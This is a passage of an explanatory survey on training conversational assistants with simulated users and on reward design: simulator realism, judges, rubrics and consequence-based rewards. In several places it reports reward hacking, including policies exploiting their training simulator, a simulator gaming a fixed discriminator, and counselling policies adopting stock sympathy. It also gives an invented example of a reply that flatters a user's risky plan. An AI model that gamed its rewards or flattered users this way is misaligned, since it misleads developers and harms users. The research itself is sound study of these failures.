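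Suh and colleagues found that switching the persona-prompted simulator to larger, newer and stronger models made no statistically significant difference. Assistants trained with Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B as the simulator had win rates of 60.0% and 63.3% over the untrained assistant, compared with 61.3% for the original simulator. With fine-tuned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the win rates were 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0%. Only the largest was clearly better than the other two, but even the smallest led to a higher win rate than the prompted 32-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning a larger model lets it imitate people more accurately, whereas a stronger model with the same prompt may just write more fluently than people do.

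### Testing with unfamiliar simulators

User studies are expensive. A cheaper check is cross-simulator testing, in which each assistant talks to simulated users it did not train with. The table shows the judges' average scores out of 100. Suh and colleagues fine-tuned the simulator in the last row on a separate set of WildChat conversations and used it only for testing.

| Tested with | Untrained | Trained with prompted user | Trained with prompted user, real opening | Trained with prompted user, persona | Trained with fine-tuned user |
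|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted user | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Prompted user, real opening | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Prompted user, persona | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned user | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned user | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

A policy can learn to exploit the quirks of its own simulator, and a test with that simulator can't detect this. The assistant trained with the simplest prompted user gained 20 points when tested with that user and practically tied for the best score, but it trails by almost 10 points when tested with the second fine-tuned user. A developer who tested only with the training simulator would therefore overrate the simplest prompted user.

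Cross-simulator testing ranked the assistants in the same order as people did, but it exaggerated the gains. In tests with each of the two fine-tuned users, the assistant trained with the simplest prompted user scored 12 points above the untrained one, while people saw no improvement. One likely reason is that the same judges produced both the test scores and the training reward. The method is therefore more useful for choosing between simulators than for estimating how much real users will benefit.

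The gap also widened as conversations went on. Scores stayed roughly flat in longer conversations with the prompted user but fell in those with the fine-tuned user, and they fell faster for an assistant trained with a prompted user. Suh and colleagues compare this to the way a policy's errors compound once it leaves the conditions it trained in.

All these results come from small assistants, of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, trained on English conversations of at most five exchanges. A much stronger model may already cope with vague or impatient people, so a poor simulator may harm it less. The fine-tuned simulator learned from people's replies to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. As training changes the assistant, it may say things unlike anything in that data, and the simulated replies may then become unrealistic. Suh and colleagues suggest starting short simulated conversations from different points in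 real ones. That would limit the errors, but it would also leave fewer exchanges in which an early question could prove useful.

### Why prompted users might train poor assistants

The explanation that Suh and colleagues give for their result has three premises:

1. A prompted language model makes an overly cooperative and predictable user.
2. The policy therefore trains on a narrow range of conversations.
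3. Its gains do not transfer to people, because people's conversations fall outside that range.

The evidence for excessive cooperation is strong, at least for the most capable models. In conversational search, *AutoSim* (2026) found that a prompted user averaged 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. Instructions to be terse and examples of real messages changed the averages, but a classifier could still separate real sessions from simulated ones with an AUC of at least 0.85. AUC is the probability that the classifier rates a random real session as more human than a random simulated one, so guessing would give 0.5. Prompted users also reveal too much of the task in their first message. In the tests by Gul and colleagues, two prompted models conveyed 70 to 77% of it there, while real people conveyed 56%.

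All this makes the assistant's job easier. *MIMESIS* reports how often the same agent, GPT-5.5, completed customer-service tasks with different users. It succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people, 82.4 to 84.4% with three leading commercial models playing the customer, and only about 48% with two small Qwen3.5 models. So prompted users can also be harder to serve than people, perhaps because a small model loses track of the goal it was given.

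The premise of a narrow range is only partly right. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, compared 24 simulators with real users in coding and writing conversations from WildChat. A language model described how each user made requests, gave background, reacted and so on. An algorithm then sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters of similar behaviour. If P(c) is the share of real conversations in cluster *c* and Q(c) the share of simulated ones, then

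forward divergence = Σ P(c) × log( P(c) / Q(c) )

is large when the simulator misses common human behaviours. For example, a behaviour that makes up 20% of real conversations and 2% of simulated ones contributes 0.2 × ln 10, or about 0.46, to the sum. Swapping P and Q gives the backward divergence, which is large when the simulator often does things that people rarely do.

For most simulators, the forward and backward divergences from real users are about equal. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the closest to real users, scored 0.482 forward and 0.471 backward on writing tasks, against 0.016 and 0.017 for a comparison between two groups of real users. Prompted users thus leave out some human behaviour, which raises the forward divergence, and add behaviour of their own, which raises the backward one. Asking for more variety may therefore just produce more unrealistic users. Most of the simulators also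 behaved much like one another, so replacing one popular model with another does little to widen the range of behaviour. Combining simulators that behave differently did bring the mixture closer to real users. Model size was again an unreliable guide, since Llama's 8-billion-parameter model came closer to real users than its 70-billion-parameter one.

Gains from training against prompted users can carry over to real people's requests. All three prompted simulators that Suh and colleagues tried improved results on WildBench, which consists of such requests. But the gains were smaller than those from a fine-tuned simulator, and they disappeared in the one user study, which tested the simulator with the simplest prompt. The experiments don't show that a narrow range is the cause, because the fine-tuned user also writes differently, withholds more information and is more ambiguous, and any of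 these could have made the difference.

### Training a better simulator

If prompting is not enough, developers can train the simulator. Choosing a reward is difficult because each kind of fidelity needs its own measure, and a simulator can exploit these measures too.

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, worked on the stability of the persona. A language model playing a depressed patient may become cheerful after a few kind words, and a simulated student may abandon its learning style for one that is easier to teach. A therapist or teacher model trained with such users would get high scores for very little. The paper defines three measures, all of which rely on a judge's yes-or-no decisions:

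- Prompt-to-line consistency is the share of the user's lines that fit its persona description.
- Line-to-line consistency is the share of lines that contradict none of the user's earlier lines.
- Question-and-answer consistency checks whether questions about the persona, such as whether the patient likes crowds, get the same answers from the conversation as from the description.

Abdulhai and colleagues used prompt-to-line consistency as the reward for training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to play the user. Compared with the untrained simulator, the score rose by 58.5% in open-ended conversation, 20.6% for simulated students and 37.6% for simulated patients. It remained high in conversations of up to 60 turns. However, the reward treats the persona as fixed, and people change their minds. A simulated patient who feels somewhat better after good counselling might score lower, which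 would be a serious flaw in an environment meant to reward good counselling. The experiment trained only the simulator, so it did not test whether consistent patients produce better therapists.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, instead reward a simulator for being hard to tell from a particular person. Their method is called Turing-RL. A judge sees the person's earlier messages and two possible replies, one real and one simulated, and gives a score *s* from 1 (the real one is surely human) to 7 (the simulated one is). The reward is

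r = (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

A score of 4 means that the judge can't distinguish the simulated user's reply from the human's, and gives a reward of 0.5. Scores above 5 earn no more than a 5, because a reply that looks much more human than a human's probably scores well due to a weakness in the judge. This happened in early experiments.

The main alternative to Turing-RL rewards a simulator for saying roughly what the real person said. That made replies more similar in content, but a judge found them hardly more human. Turing-RL matched this content similarity, and its replies were harder to tell from human ones. In a test with 360 participants, people chose Turing-RL's chat reply over the real one 57% of the time, compared with 50% for the similarity reward and 49% for a simulator with only the initial fine-tuning. A perfect imitation would get 50%, so the 57% suggests that Turing-RL's replies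 fit people's idea of a human message slightly better than real messages do. On Reddit comments, there was no real difference between Turing-RL (50%) and the similarity reward (52%). The test covered only single replies, and the paper leaves the effect on trained assistants to future work.

Natural replies are of little use if the simulator forgets what it wants. Gul and colleagues therefore reward wording and pursuit of the goal together in their simulator, UserLM-2.0:

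reward = quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination)

Coverage is the share of the task's details that the simulator conveys, as counted by a judge. The simulator gets only a vaguer version of the task, so it can't score well by copying the list of details. Termination adds 0.2 if the simulator ends the conversation once it has conveyed all the details and subtracts 0.2 if it ends too soon. Quality is 0 if the simulator repeats itself word for word or starts acting as the assistant, which cancels the rest of the reward.

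A discriminator, a small model trained to separate real users' messages from simulated ones, scores the simulator's naturalness. The simulator gets 1 if its messages are rated more likely real than simulated, and 0 otherwise. With a fixed discriminator, the simulator learned within 75 training steps that long messages in short conversations always scored 1. To stop such tricks from working, Gul and colleagues retrain the discriminator every 25 steps on the simulator's latest output.

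In the table, "natural" means that a conversation fooled at least one of the three detectors. A "valid" conversation must also convey at least 80% of the details, end properly and pass the quality check.

| Simulator | Details conveyed | Natural | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only (starting point) | 76.0% | 68.2% | 27.8% |
| No naturalness reward | 90.4% | 42.0% | 20.7% |
| Fixed discriminator | 88.7% | 11.3% | 7.8% |
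| Language-model judge, 1–5 rating | 91.6% | 14.0% | 10.5% |
| Retrained discriminator (UserLM-2.0) | 88.0% | 71.8% | 46.2% |
| Real people | 96.0% | 100% | 80.2% |

A poor naturalness reward was worse than none. UserLM-2.0 produced more than three times as many valid conversations as the simulator from Suh and colleagues (14.1%), though its rate fell to 12.6% on tasks with seven details. The claim that training preserved its naturalness depends on a lenient rule that requires fooling only one detector. Gul and colleagues trained a separate detector for each simulator, and the one for UserLM-2.0 gave its conversations an average 9.4% probability of being real, down from 25.3% for the model it was trained from. With a detector trained on conversations from all the simulators, the probability also fell, from 50.7% to 36.1%. Only Pangram, a general-purpose detector of AI text, rated the messages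 more human than before.

*MIMESIS* goes furthest in connecting the simulator to its purpose. Its 9-billion-parameter simulator first learns from human conversations, including some in which people reported why they wrote each message and what they thought of the reply. It is then trained to show 13 awkward but common behaviours, such as hiding the criteria it will use to judge the result, adding requirements one by one, or refusing to answer a clarifying question. A judge checks whether each behaviour appears naturally, at a sensible moment and without contradicting the task.

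The developers at Meta then froze the simulator and trained agents in the UserRL gyms, again keeping three gyms for testing. Agents trained with MIMESIS averaged 29.54 points across nine unfamiliar simulated users, against 26.10 for agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. They scored higher with all nine, by 1.5 to 4.6 points. This is the cross-simulator test described above with a wider range of users, and it supports the view that realistic users train more adaptable agents. All nine were language models, though, so the size of the benefit with human users is unknown.

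### Users who say less

Real users often leave things out. *Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that imitating this by removing some of what a cooperative simulator says does not necessarily help. In the experiment, sentences in the simulated user's replies were replaced with the word "inaudible" at a fixed rate of 20% or 40%. The simulated user did not know that anything was missing, and its task, knowledge and goals stayed the same, so only the amount of information reaching the agent changed. A prompt asking for a vaguer user might also change what that user wants.

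The agents handled shop customers' requests in τ²-bench and travel and restaurant bookings in ToolWOZ. These are the success rates of the 4-billion-parameter agent, trained with ordinary GRPO:

| Trained with | τ²-bench, full replies | τ²-bench, 40% missing | ToolWOZ, full replies | ToolWOZ, 40% missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full replies | 53.9% | 41.2% | 85.5% | 74.6% |
| 40% missing | 47.1% | 39.2% | 85.9% | 74.8% |

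Missing sentences hurt both agents, and training with them gave no advantage. Any gain from mixing the two kinds of user or gradually removing more text was within the variation between repeated runs. A prompt that made the agent ask questions five times as often barely changed its success rate. The agent had trouble knowing which missing detail mattered. When Bao and colleagues went back to points where a necessary detail had probably been lost, a single request at the right moment recovered up to 41% of the possible improvement, while asking after every gap recovered only 12%.

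Ordinary GRPO can't teach this easily because it gives every turn of a conversation the same credit. In Bao and colleagues' method, STAGPO, the agent writes private notes on what the task needs, what is missing and what it has tried. STAGPO then compares turns from different rollouts whose notes describe the same situation. With 40% of sentences missing in both training and testing, this raised ToolWOZ success from 74.8% to 81.5% for the larger agent and from 72.0% to 76.8% for a 2-billion-parameter agent. But the larger agent reached 80.8% on the same test after STAGPO training with full replies, so most of its gain came from better credit assignment and very little from training with incomplete replies.

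These results don't contradict those of Suh and colleagues, whose fine-tuned user differs from a prompted one in far more than how much it reveals. Like the results with RLVER's strict user, they are evidence against the idea that a more difficult user is automatically a better training partner. The experiment also leaves out an important part of the problem, which is noticing that information is missing. The agent can see the word "inaudible", but a person who forgets to mention a deadline leaves no such sign.

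### When the user is playing fiction

In interactive fiction, the user usually has no list of details to convey, so coverage hardly applies. The user's taste, the pace they like and when they lose interest matter more. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that a simulator should imitate a particular person. Five volunteers had long conversations with fictional characters and rated their satisfaction at each turn, for a total of 5,133 turns. The researchers fine-tuned a separate simulator for each volunteer, and each simulator also learned when that person would leave.

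A judge then had to pick the real message from a pair. It picked the simulated message 56.1% of the time with the personal simulators, 18.0% with a prompted model, and 24.2% with a prompted model given a written profile of the person. A rate of 50% would mean that the real and simulated messages were indistinguishable. Prompted models tend to write their turns like passages from a novel, which real customers mostly don't do. This also affects the character's replies, because the character responds to the quality of the writing it receives, and the simulator can end up doing most of the storytelling.

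The volunteers' preferences differed too. Zhu and colleagues derived a personal set of scoring rules from each volunteer's ratings. A judge then used these rules and the person's next message to compare two turns that the person had rated differently, and it picked the higher-rated one 61.3% of the time. When the judge had the same information but used general rules for good role-play, it was right 50.7% of the time, which is close to chance. Even the personal rules are still a weak guide to satisfaction.

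When the five simulators talked to 16 models, four models ranked first with at least one simulator. Qwen3-Max ranked first for one user and thirteenth for another. Some of the leads were tiny, and the scores came from a judge rather than the volunteers, so the exact winners mean little, but the large differences in rank are harder to dismiss. Zhu and colleagues used the simulators only to evaluate models, and five people are far too few to represent a product's customers. Still, their results suggest that an average customer may be the wrong training target for fiction, because a policy that learns to please that customer could settle on a style few actual customers would choose.

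## Rewarding the quality of the response

A response-quality reward scores the policy's reply regardless of how the user then reacts or fares. It is a function R(x, a), where x is the context and a is the reply. The context includes the conversation so far and may include information the policy doesn't have, such as the correct diagnosis in a medical scenario. A consequence reward also takes the user's later reaction or outcome as an input.

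A reward measures response quality if the score stays the same when the user's later reaction changes but the policy's text does not. RLVER's emotion score doesn't meet this criterion, because the same words of comfort receive 0.9 with a user who finishes at 90 and 0.2 with one who finishes at 20. A score from a judge that is given only the conversation up to and including the reply does meet it, because the judge has no access to the reaction.

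A judge that reads the whole conversation, including the user's turns, may partly reward the user's reactions rather than the quality of the replies. The two are hard to separate because each user message in the middle of a conversation is both a reaction to the previous reply and context for the next one. A cheerful reply suits "my dog is much better" but not "my dog died", so its score should depend on which the user wrote. A test for this problem therefore has to keep the facts the same and change only how the user receives the replies. The user's last message is the best place to make that change, because the policy writes nothing after it. If the same conversation scores higher with a grateful farewell than with a curt one, the judge is partly rewarding the user's reaction. Instructing the judge to assess only the policy's side makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, so the comparison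 is still worth running.

### Learning the score from people's choices

A preference reward model learns R from examples of people choosing between replies:

1. People see a context and two replies, a and b, and pick the better one.
2. Developers modify a language model so that it outputs a single number, r(x, a), instead of text.
3. They train it so that the numbers predict the choices.
4. They freeze the model and use its number as the policy's reward.

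The third step usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons:

P(person picks a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, a) − r(x, b)))

If the two replies have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person picks either one is 50%. A 1-point lead raises the higher-scoring reply's chance to 73%, and a 3-point lead raises it to 95%. Training minimises −log P for the choices people made, which raises the scores of the replies they picked and lowers the others. Only differences matter, so adding 10 to every score in a context changes no prediction. Such a shift is also harmless with GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean. *ESCRAG-R1* (2026), a method for training emotional-support models, gets its main reward from a model trained on preference pairs and adds a second reward for following the required output format.

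A preference reward model removes the need to write down what makes a reply good, but it is hard to find out what the model has learned. It may give higher scores to replies that are long or use warm words, and tests on held-out choices don't necessarily reveal this. *Echo-N1* (2025) compared a 72-billion-parameter reward model that outputs a number with a generative reward model, a language model that writes its judgment as text. The numeric model did slightly better on a hand-picked set of preference pairs for empathetic dialogue, but using it as the training reward led to severe reward hacking, while training with the generative model was stable. Training pushes a policy towards replies that its reward model overrates, and a fixed test set may contain few of those. The output format was only part of the difference, since comparing replies with a reference answer and giving all-or-nothing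 rewards also made training more robust.

### Criteria that change with the conversation

The main alternative is a judge with a rubric, a written list of criteria. The judge gives the reply a score sᵢ on each criterion, and the reward is the weighted sum Σ wᵢsᵢ. Developers can read the rubric, see which criterion a reply failed, and change the rubric without collecting new preference data. Suh and colleagues gave their judges about the simplest kind of rubric, a helpfulness scale with a single criterion.

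A fixed rubric works less well if the user's needs change during the conversation. Someone who has just lost a job may first want sympathy, then help in making sense of what happened, and later a plan. Huang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, therefore have a model write a new rubric at every turn. Their method, CARE, always uses three dimensions: cognitive empathy (understanding the situation and perhaps reframing it), affective empathy (recognising and accepting the feelings) and proactive empathy (helping the person move forward). Before each reply, the rubric generator reads the conversation so far, assigns the dimensions weights that add up to 1, and writes specific criteria for each. A judge scores the reply on every criterion. The reward is

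r = Σ (weight of dimension × average score on its criteria)

Suppose the weights for the cognitive, affective and proactive dimensions are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 just after the user reports losing the job, and 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 once the user asks what to do next. The same two replies would then change places:

| Reply | Cognitive | Affective | Proactive | Reward early on | Reward later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
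| Comfort | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Job-search plan | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.70 |

The generator writes the rubric without access to the replies, and all six attempts in a GRPO group get the same rubric. Otherwise, each reply could be scored on criteria that happened to suit it. CARE also passes the test above, because neither the generator nor the judge has access to what the user does next.

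Huang and colleagues trained the generator, an 8-billion-parameter model, in two stages. It first learned to imitate 1,500 rubrics that a larger model had written for existing support conversations. It then trained on 2,800 pairs of replies, each with one reply that people had preferred. The generator earned a reward if its rubric led the judge to score the preferred reply higher, and a small bonus if the rubric's weights matched the kinds of support in that reply. Before the second stage, the generator gave cognitive empathy the most weight at almost every point in a conversation. Afterwards, it gave affective empathy the most weight until around turn 8, when cognitive empathy overtook it. The policy's training conversations lasted only eight turns, so it was probably trained mostly for the early phase.

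In the experiments, CARE's reward replaced two consequence rewards, RLVER's emotion score and the reward from *MICA* (2026), which scores each reply by how far it moves the simulated user towards having its emotional needs met. All the policies below started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The judge was DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is newer than the judge in the original tests, and RLVER's score is much lower with it.

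| Training | Sentient Benchmark | EQ-Bench 3 | EMPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1 | 42.5 | 15.4 |
| RLVER, original reward | 46.5 | 44.2 | 26.1 |
| MICA, original reward | 79.0 | 51.5 | 52.1 |
| RLVER with CARE | 91.4 | 55.9 | 95.8 |

CARE also scored highest with two other judges, but the size of the gain is uncertain. On EMPA, GPT-5.5 gave the CARE policy 38.4 points, compared with 95.8 from the original judge, and gave MICA 25.4. CARE's largest improvement was on EMPA, which is also the source of its three dimensions, so the test and the reward share a definition of empathy. A comparison by 15 annotators with psychology-related backgrounds provides more independent evidence. They picked the best of three anonymous replies, choosing CARE's in 51.5% of cases, RLVER's in 24.6% and MICA's in 23.9%.

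CARE scores every turn, whereas RLVER gives one reward for the whole conversation. This may partly explain CARE's advantage, but scoring every turn wasn't enough on its own. The policy reached only 41.6 on the Sentient Benchmark, below RLVER, with six fixed criteria and changing weights, and 64.2 with changing criteria and equal weights. A scalar reward model taken from MICA did worst, at 22.9, but it may have been a poor fit for RLVER's training set-up, since MICA itself scored 79.0.

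On 166 new pairs, the judge using the rubrics chose the reply that people preferred in 59.4% of cases and the other reply in 29.1%, with ties in the rest. It is somewhat surprising that training with such imperfect rubrics produced a policy that people clearly preferred. Perhaps the errors partly cancel out over many comparisons.

### Scoring a whole session

A judge that scores one reply at a time can miss problems that only show up over a conversation. *DynSess* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a character who ends every reply to an upset user with a question such as "Did something happen?" Each reply looks attentive and scores well, but after several turns the user has heard the same formula repeated and received no real response.

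The DynSess judge reads a whole session, usually of ten turns, and scores the character on initiative in moving the story along, human-likeness, consistency with the role, and coherence. For each of these, it looks for listed behaviours with positive or negative weights:

score = 3 + sum of the weights of the behaviours found, limited to the range 1 to 5

The judge deducts points if, for instance, the character repeats a sentence pattern, forgets a name from an earlier turn or drifts into the voice of a generic assistant. To score above 3, the character must do something specific, such as returning to a detail from early in the story. In the published prompts, the judge does the arithmetic itself and returns a whole number.

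This is the borderline case from the beginning of the section. The judge is instructed to assess the character, but it also deducts points if the user has to introduce almost every new topic. A talkative user could therefore lower the score without any change in the character's text. Zhang and colleagues limit this effect by prompting the simulated user to be lazy, reply in 10 to 20 words and introduce no new topics. The character then has to lead, which may suit passive customers better than those who want to direct the story.

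To check the DynSess judge, three annotators held 50-turn conversations with five models and rated them. On initiative, the judge ordered pairs of models the same way as the annotators 83% of the time. When it scored turn by turn, agreement was only 20%, much worse than guessing. The gap was smaller for coherence (73% against 63%), and five models are too few for precise estimates. Removing the detailed rubric lowered agreement on initiative by 10 percentage points and nearly doubled the average error in the scores. For GRPO, ordering mistakes do more harm than scores that are uniformly too high.

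The session score had less effect as a training reward than these figures might suggest. Zhang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on eight complete sessions per character, with the average of the four scores as the reward, and compared it with a version trained by ordinary GRPO on single turns. The session-trained model scored 4.46 with their own judge, against 4.30 for the single-turn version. Human raters gave the two models almost the same score (3.35 and 3.34). They rated the session-trained model higher for initiative (3.39 against 3.20) but lower for human-likeness (3.25 against 3.32) and consistency with its role (3.46 against 3.55). The advantage was clearer with another method, which learns from pairs of better and worse ten-turn segments instead of new conversations. Human raters gave its session-level version 3.37 and its turn-level version 3.22.

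### Quality when the policy plays a character

When the policy plays a fictional character, a good reply isn't necessarily correct or helpful. A rude reply may be excellent for a villain, and a helpful one may be wrong if the character couldn't know the answer. In *HER*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the standards that apply. They had a language model explain the preferred choice in about 316,000 pairs of role-play replies, which produced 36,373 different principles. Clustering and expert editing reduced these to 51 in 12 groups, including character, relationships, emotion, plot, safety and the rules of the fictional world. For example, relationships should deepen gradually, and actions and body language should show emotions.

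Not all 51 principles matter in every scene, so the HER reward model first selects or writes those that fit. In one scene, two men are diving for a plane wreck in the Tigris. One has hit his head but wants to go back down. In the first candidate reply, his friend says they need to work together. In the second, the friend points out that the current has already carried them a mile and will drag him under. The reward model applied seven principles, and the second reply won on six, including safety and tension. It lost on realistic action because the friend takes off his mask in the water.

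The reward model agreed with human experts much more often when its principles were chosen to fit the scene. With general principles and a separate score for each reply, it agreed with them on 60% of 4,739 pairs. Agreement rose to 86% with principles for the particular scene, to 88% with direct comparison of the two replies, and to 93% with written reasoning. The 93% figure looks too high as an estimate of general accuracy, because two experts agreed with each other only 84% of the time on a smaller sample, and Du and colleagues report 74% accuracy for their reward model on another test of 800 pairs.

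When the reward model was trained on unbalanced data, it increasingly judged one reply better on every principle, and the share of mixed verdicts fell from 18% to 6%. With more balanced examples, this share stayed at about 70%, and accuracy was 4 percentage points higher.

Du and colleagues train the policy by having a reward model compare the policy's reply with one from a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. The reward is 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. The policy plans each reply in private notes that the reward model doesn't see, but the reward model does judge the character's own thoughts, which are part of the story. Because the frozen copy never improves, the policy may come to win all eight comparisons in a group and learn nothing more from that scene.

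On CoSER, a test based on scenes from novels, the original 32-billion-parameter model scored 22.9. Training on example conversations raised the score to 50.9, and reinforcement learning added only 2.2 points. On MiniMax's Role-Play Bench, the two stages contributed about equally, raising the score from 50.8 to 58.4 and then to 65.7.

Role-Play Bench is an evaluation rather than a training reward, but it offers a different answer to the question of what to score. MiniMax explains the idea with a tsundere, a type of character from Japanese fiction who hides affection behind hostility. If the user asks "Do you like me?", the character might blush and deny it, or coldly call the user annoying. People could reasonably disagree about which reply is best, but "Yes, I really like you" is clearly out of character. The benchmark therefore looks for definite errors in three areas:

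| Area | Share of the score | Examples of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Worlds | 50% | Confusing one character with another, or letting two people talk after they have walked apart |
| Stories | 25% | Repeating the plot, going nowhere, or acting out of character |
| Preferences | 25% | Speaking for the user, ignoring the user, or leaving no opening for a reply |

Each session has 100 turns, and only the character's side counts towards the score. A reply can leave an opening even if the user doesn't take it up, because this depends on the text. MiniMax's own model ranked first overall, with 84.7 points, but fifth for stories. The company reports, without giving a figure, that the benchmark closely tracks results in its products.

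Counting errors makes disagreements easier to settle, but a character can avoid most errors and still be boring. To prevent this, Role-Play Bench counts vague content and a stagnant plot as errors. Judging these is partly a matter of taste, so the method reduces subjectivity but doesn't remove it.

### Why ignore the user's reaction?

The strongest reason to reward the quality of the response is that users often can't judge it. The simulated patient with swollen lips in ResidencyRL might be happy with advice to take an allergy tablet, but a judge given the correct diagnosis can give that conversation a low score. Users may also fail to notice bad legal advice, a hidden security flaw in code, or a false claim in a lesson.

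A response-quality reward also doesn't require a simulated user to react believably, so developers can use it for static-context training on recorded conversations. If they include a simulated user, its unrealistic moods can still lead the conversation into unusual situations, but they don't directly determine the score.

Finally, a reward for quality can penalise a harmful reply that pleases the user. The illustrator in the example from Wei and colleagues got angrier when the policy took her side against her partner, so its reward was low. Another user might have enjoyed hearing that it was all the partner's fault, and the same reply would have earned a high reward. A rubric can penalise the reply in both cases. MiniMax similarly discards positive signals from its annotators when the text fails basic quality standards, such as one that is broken but funny.

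### The problem of stock sympathy

"That sounds really hard, and it makes sense that you feel this way" politely acknowledges and accepts a feeling. It suits almost any unhappy person and could score well on many rubrics for emotional support, but a policy that learned to say little else would help nobody. In *Listening to the Echo*, Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2026) object more generally that rewards defined by experts can diverge from what helps the user. More training with the same reward cannot correct this mismatch, because R(x, a) includes no information about the user after the response.

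*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) lists habits of a counselling policy that at first look like good practice. The policy restated people's messages in longer, more clinical language, explained at length why a technique works, and assured people that an exercise would be no burden before they had agreed to try it.

Defenders can reply that these are faults of particular criteria, which developers can improve. The counselling project added a penalty for each habit, but this only works once the habit has been noticed, and a policy can develop new ones during long training. Scoring the whole session can catch a phrase that recurs in every reply. CARE's criteria for affective empathy exclude formulaic displays of sympathy from the start, and its poor result with six fixed criteria suggests that specific criteria are important.

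They can also point out that consequence rewards don't prevent stock replies. According to Huang and colleagues, the policies trained with RLVER and MICA relied heavily on paraphrasing the user, even though both rewards depended on the simulated user's state. CARE moved them towards other kinds of support, such as helping the user see the situation differently. On the Sentient Benchmark, the simulated user's mood improved more under a reward that ignored it than under the reward that measured it.

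This is good evidence against the claim that scoring the text must lead to empty sympathy. It is weaker evidence that people who talk to such a policy will feel better, because the moods in the benchmark came from a language model and the 15 annotators were choosing between replies to somebody else's problems.

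## Rewarding what happens to the user

A consequence reward adds a third input to the context x and the reply a. It has the form F(x, a, u), where u is what follows on the user's side. This can be as small as the user's next message or as large as the result of a decision a year later. Ye and colleagues, who use this notation, train the policy to maximise

average of F(x, a, u), with a drawn from the policy and u from P(u | x, a)

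where P(u | x, a) is the probability of each possible reaction to the reply. With real users, P describes how people behave. In training, it describes how the simulated user behaves.

The average of F over all possible reactions to a reply depends only on x and a, so a judge that knew every possible reaction and its probability could give that average as the reward without simulating anything. No judge knows this, so the practical argument for consequence rewards is that writing a plausible reaction and then scoring it may be easier for a model than estimating the reply's value directly.

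Developers use at least five kinds of signal, which differ in how far they reach:

| Signal | What it records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Next reply | The user's next message, such as thanks or an objection | Complaints that the user keeps private |
| Reported mood | An emotion score from the simulated user, as in RLVER | Whether the user is better off |
| Private rating | The simulated user's hidden opinion of the reply | Mistakes that the user can't notice |
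| Checked task result | Whether a program finds that the task is done | Anything the program doesn't check |
| Later outcome | What happens after the user acts on the advice | Little in principle, but developers rarely observe it |

### Two replies to one bad plan

Suppose a user wants to put all their savings into a friend's food truck and asks the policy for advice. Reply A calls this a brave decision and wishes them luck. Reply B points out that the plan leaves no money for rent if the truck takes a few months to make a profit. The numbers below are invented. Each reward runs from 0 to 1, and the advantage is the reward minus the average reward of the two replies.

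| Reward | A: endorses the plan | B: raises the flaw | Advantage of A | Advantage of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response quality | 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Mood in the next turn | 0.9 | 0.4 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Mood at the end of the conversation | 0.7 | 0.6 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Finances a year later | 0.1 | 0.7 | −0.30 | +0.30 |

A judge gives A a low score because it ignores the rent. The user enjoys A's encouragement and is hurt by B's objection. By the end of the conversation, the user who received B has worked out a smaller investment and mostly cheered up. A year later, that user still has some savings, while the user who received A has almost none. Training on either mood reward would make A more likely, while training on response quality or the later outcome would make B more likely.

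The two final moods differ by only 0.1, but because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, that lead would count as much as a lead of 0.6 in finances. Slightly different numbers would have reversed the ranking in the third row, since a user who leaves with a workable plan may well be happier than one who leaves with a compliment. Waiting until the end of the conversation therefore makes a mood reward depend less on immediate reactions, but mood still doesn't measure whether the advice was good.

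### RAPO: learning from simulated reactions

The method of Ye and colleagues, Reaction Aware Policy Optimization (RAPO), starts from ESConv, a collection of 1,295 conversations between trained annotators who played people seeking and giving emotional support. The training works as follows:

1. GPT-4o goes through about 13,000 turns of these conversations and selects 5,412 as pivotal, meaning that the supporter's reply made a difference.
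2. The policy writes four candidate replies for a selected turn, each with a short note on its strategy.
3. ESC-Role, a model fine-tuned to play people in distress, writes the user's reaction to each candidate.
4. DeepSeek-R1 reads all four candidates with their reactions. It ranks them, gives each a score between 0 and 1, and writes a criticism of each.
5. GRPO converts the four scores into advantages.
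6. The policy also learns from the written criticism of the worst candidate.

The published prompt for step 1 instructs GPT-4o to check whether a reply shows a useful support skill, and to drop greetings, small talk and empty acknowledgements. It doesn't include a check for whether the user's mood changed, so the selection depends less on consequences than the word "pivotal" suggests.

In step 6, the program computes how likely the policy was to write each word of the worst candidate. It then does this again with the user's reaction and the criticism added to the prompt, so that the better-informed policy acts as a teacher for the ordinary one. Suppose the worst reply starts giving advice in its first sentence, and the criticism says that this came too early. The policy might give the first word of the advice a probability of 10% without the criticism and 1% with it. The combined advantage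 of each token is

advantage of the whole reply + η × log( probability with criticism / probability without )

The logarithm is ln(0.01/0.10), or about −2.3, which makes this word less likely in future. A single score for the whole reply doesn't show which word caused the problem. But the weight η was only 0.001, so each correction was small.

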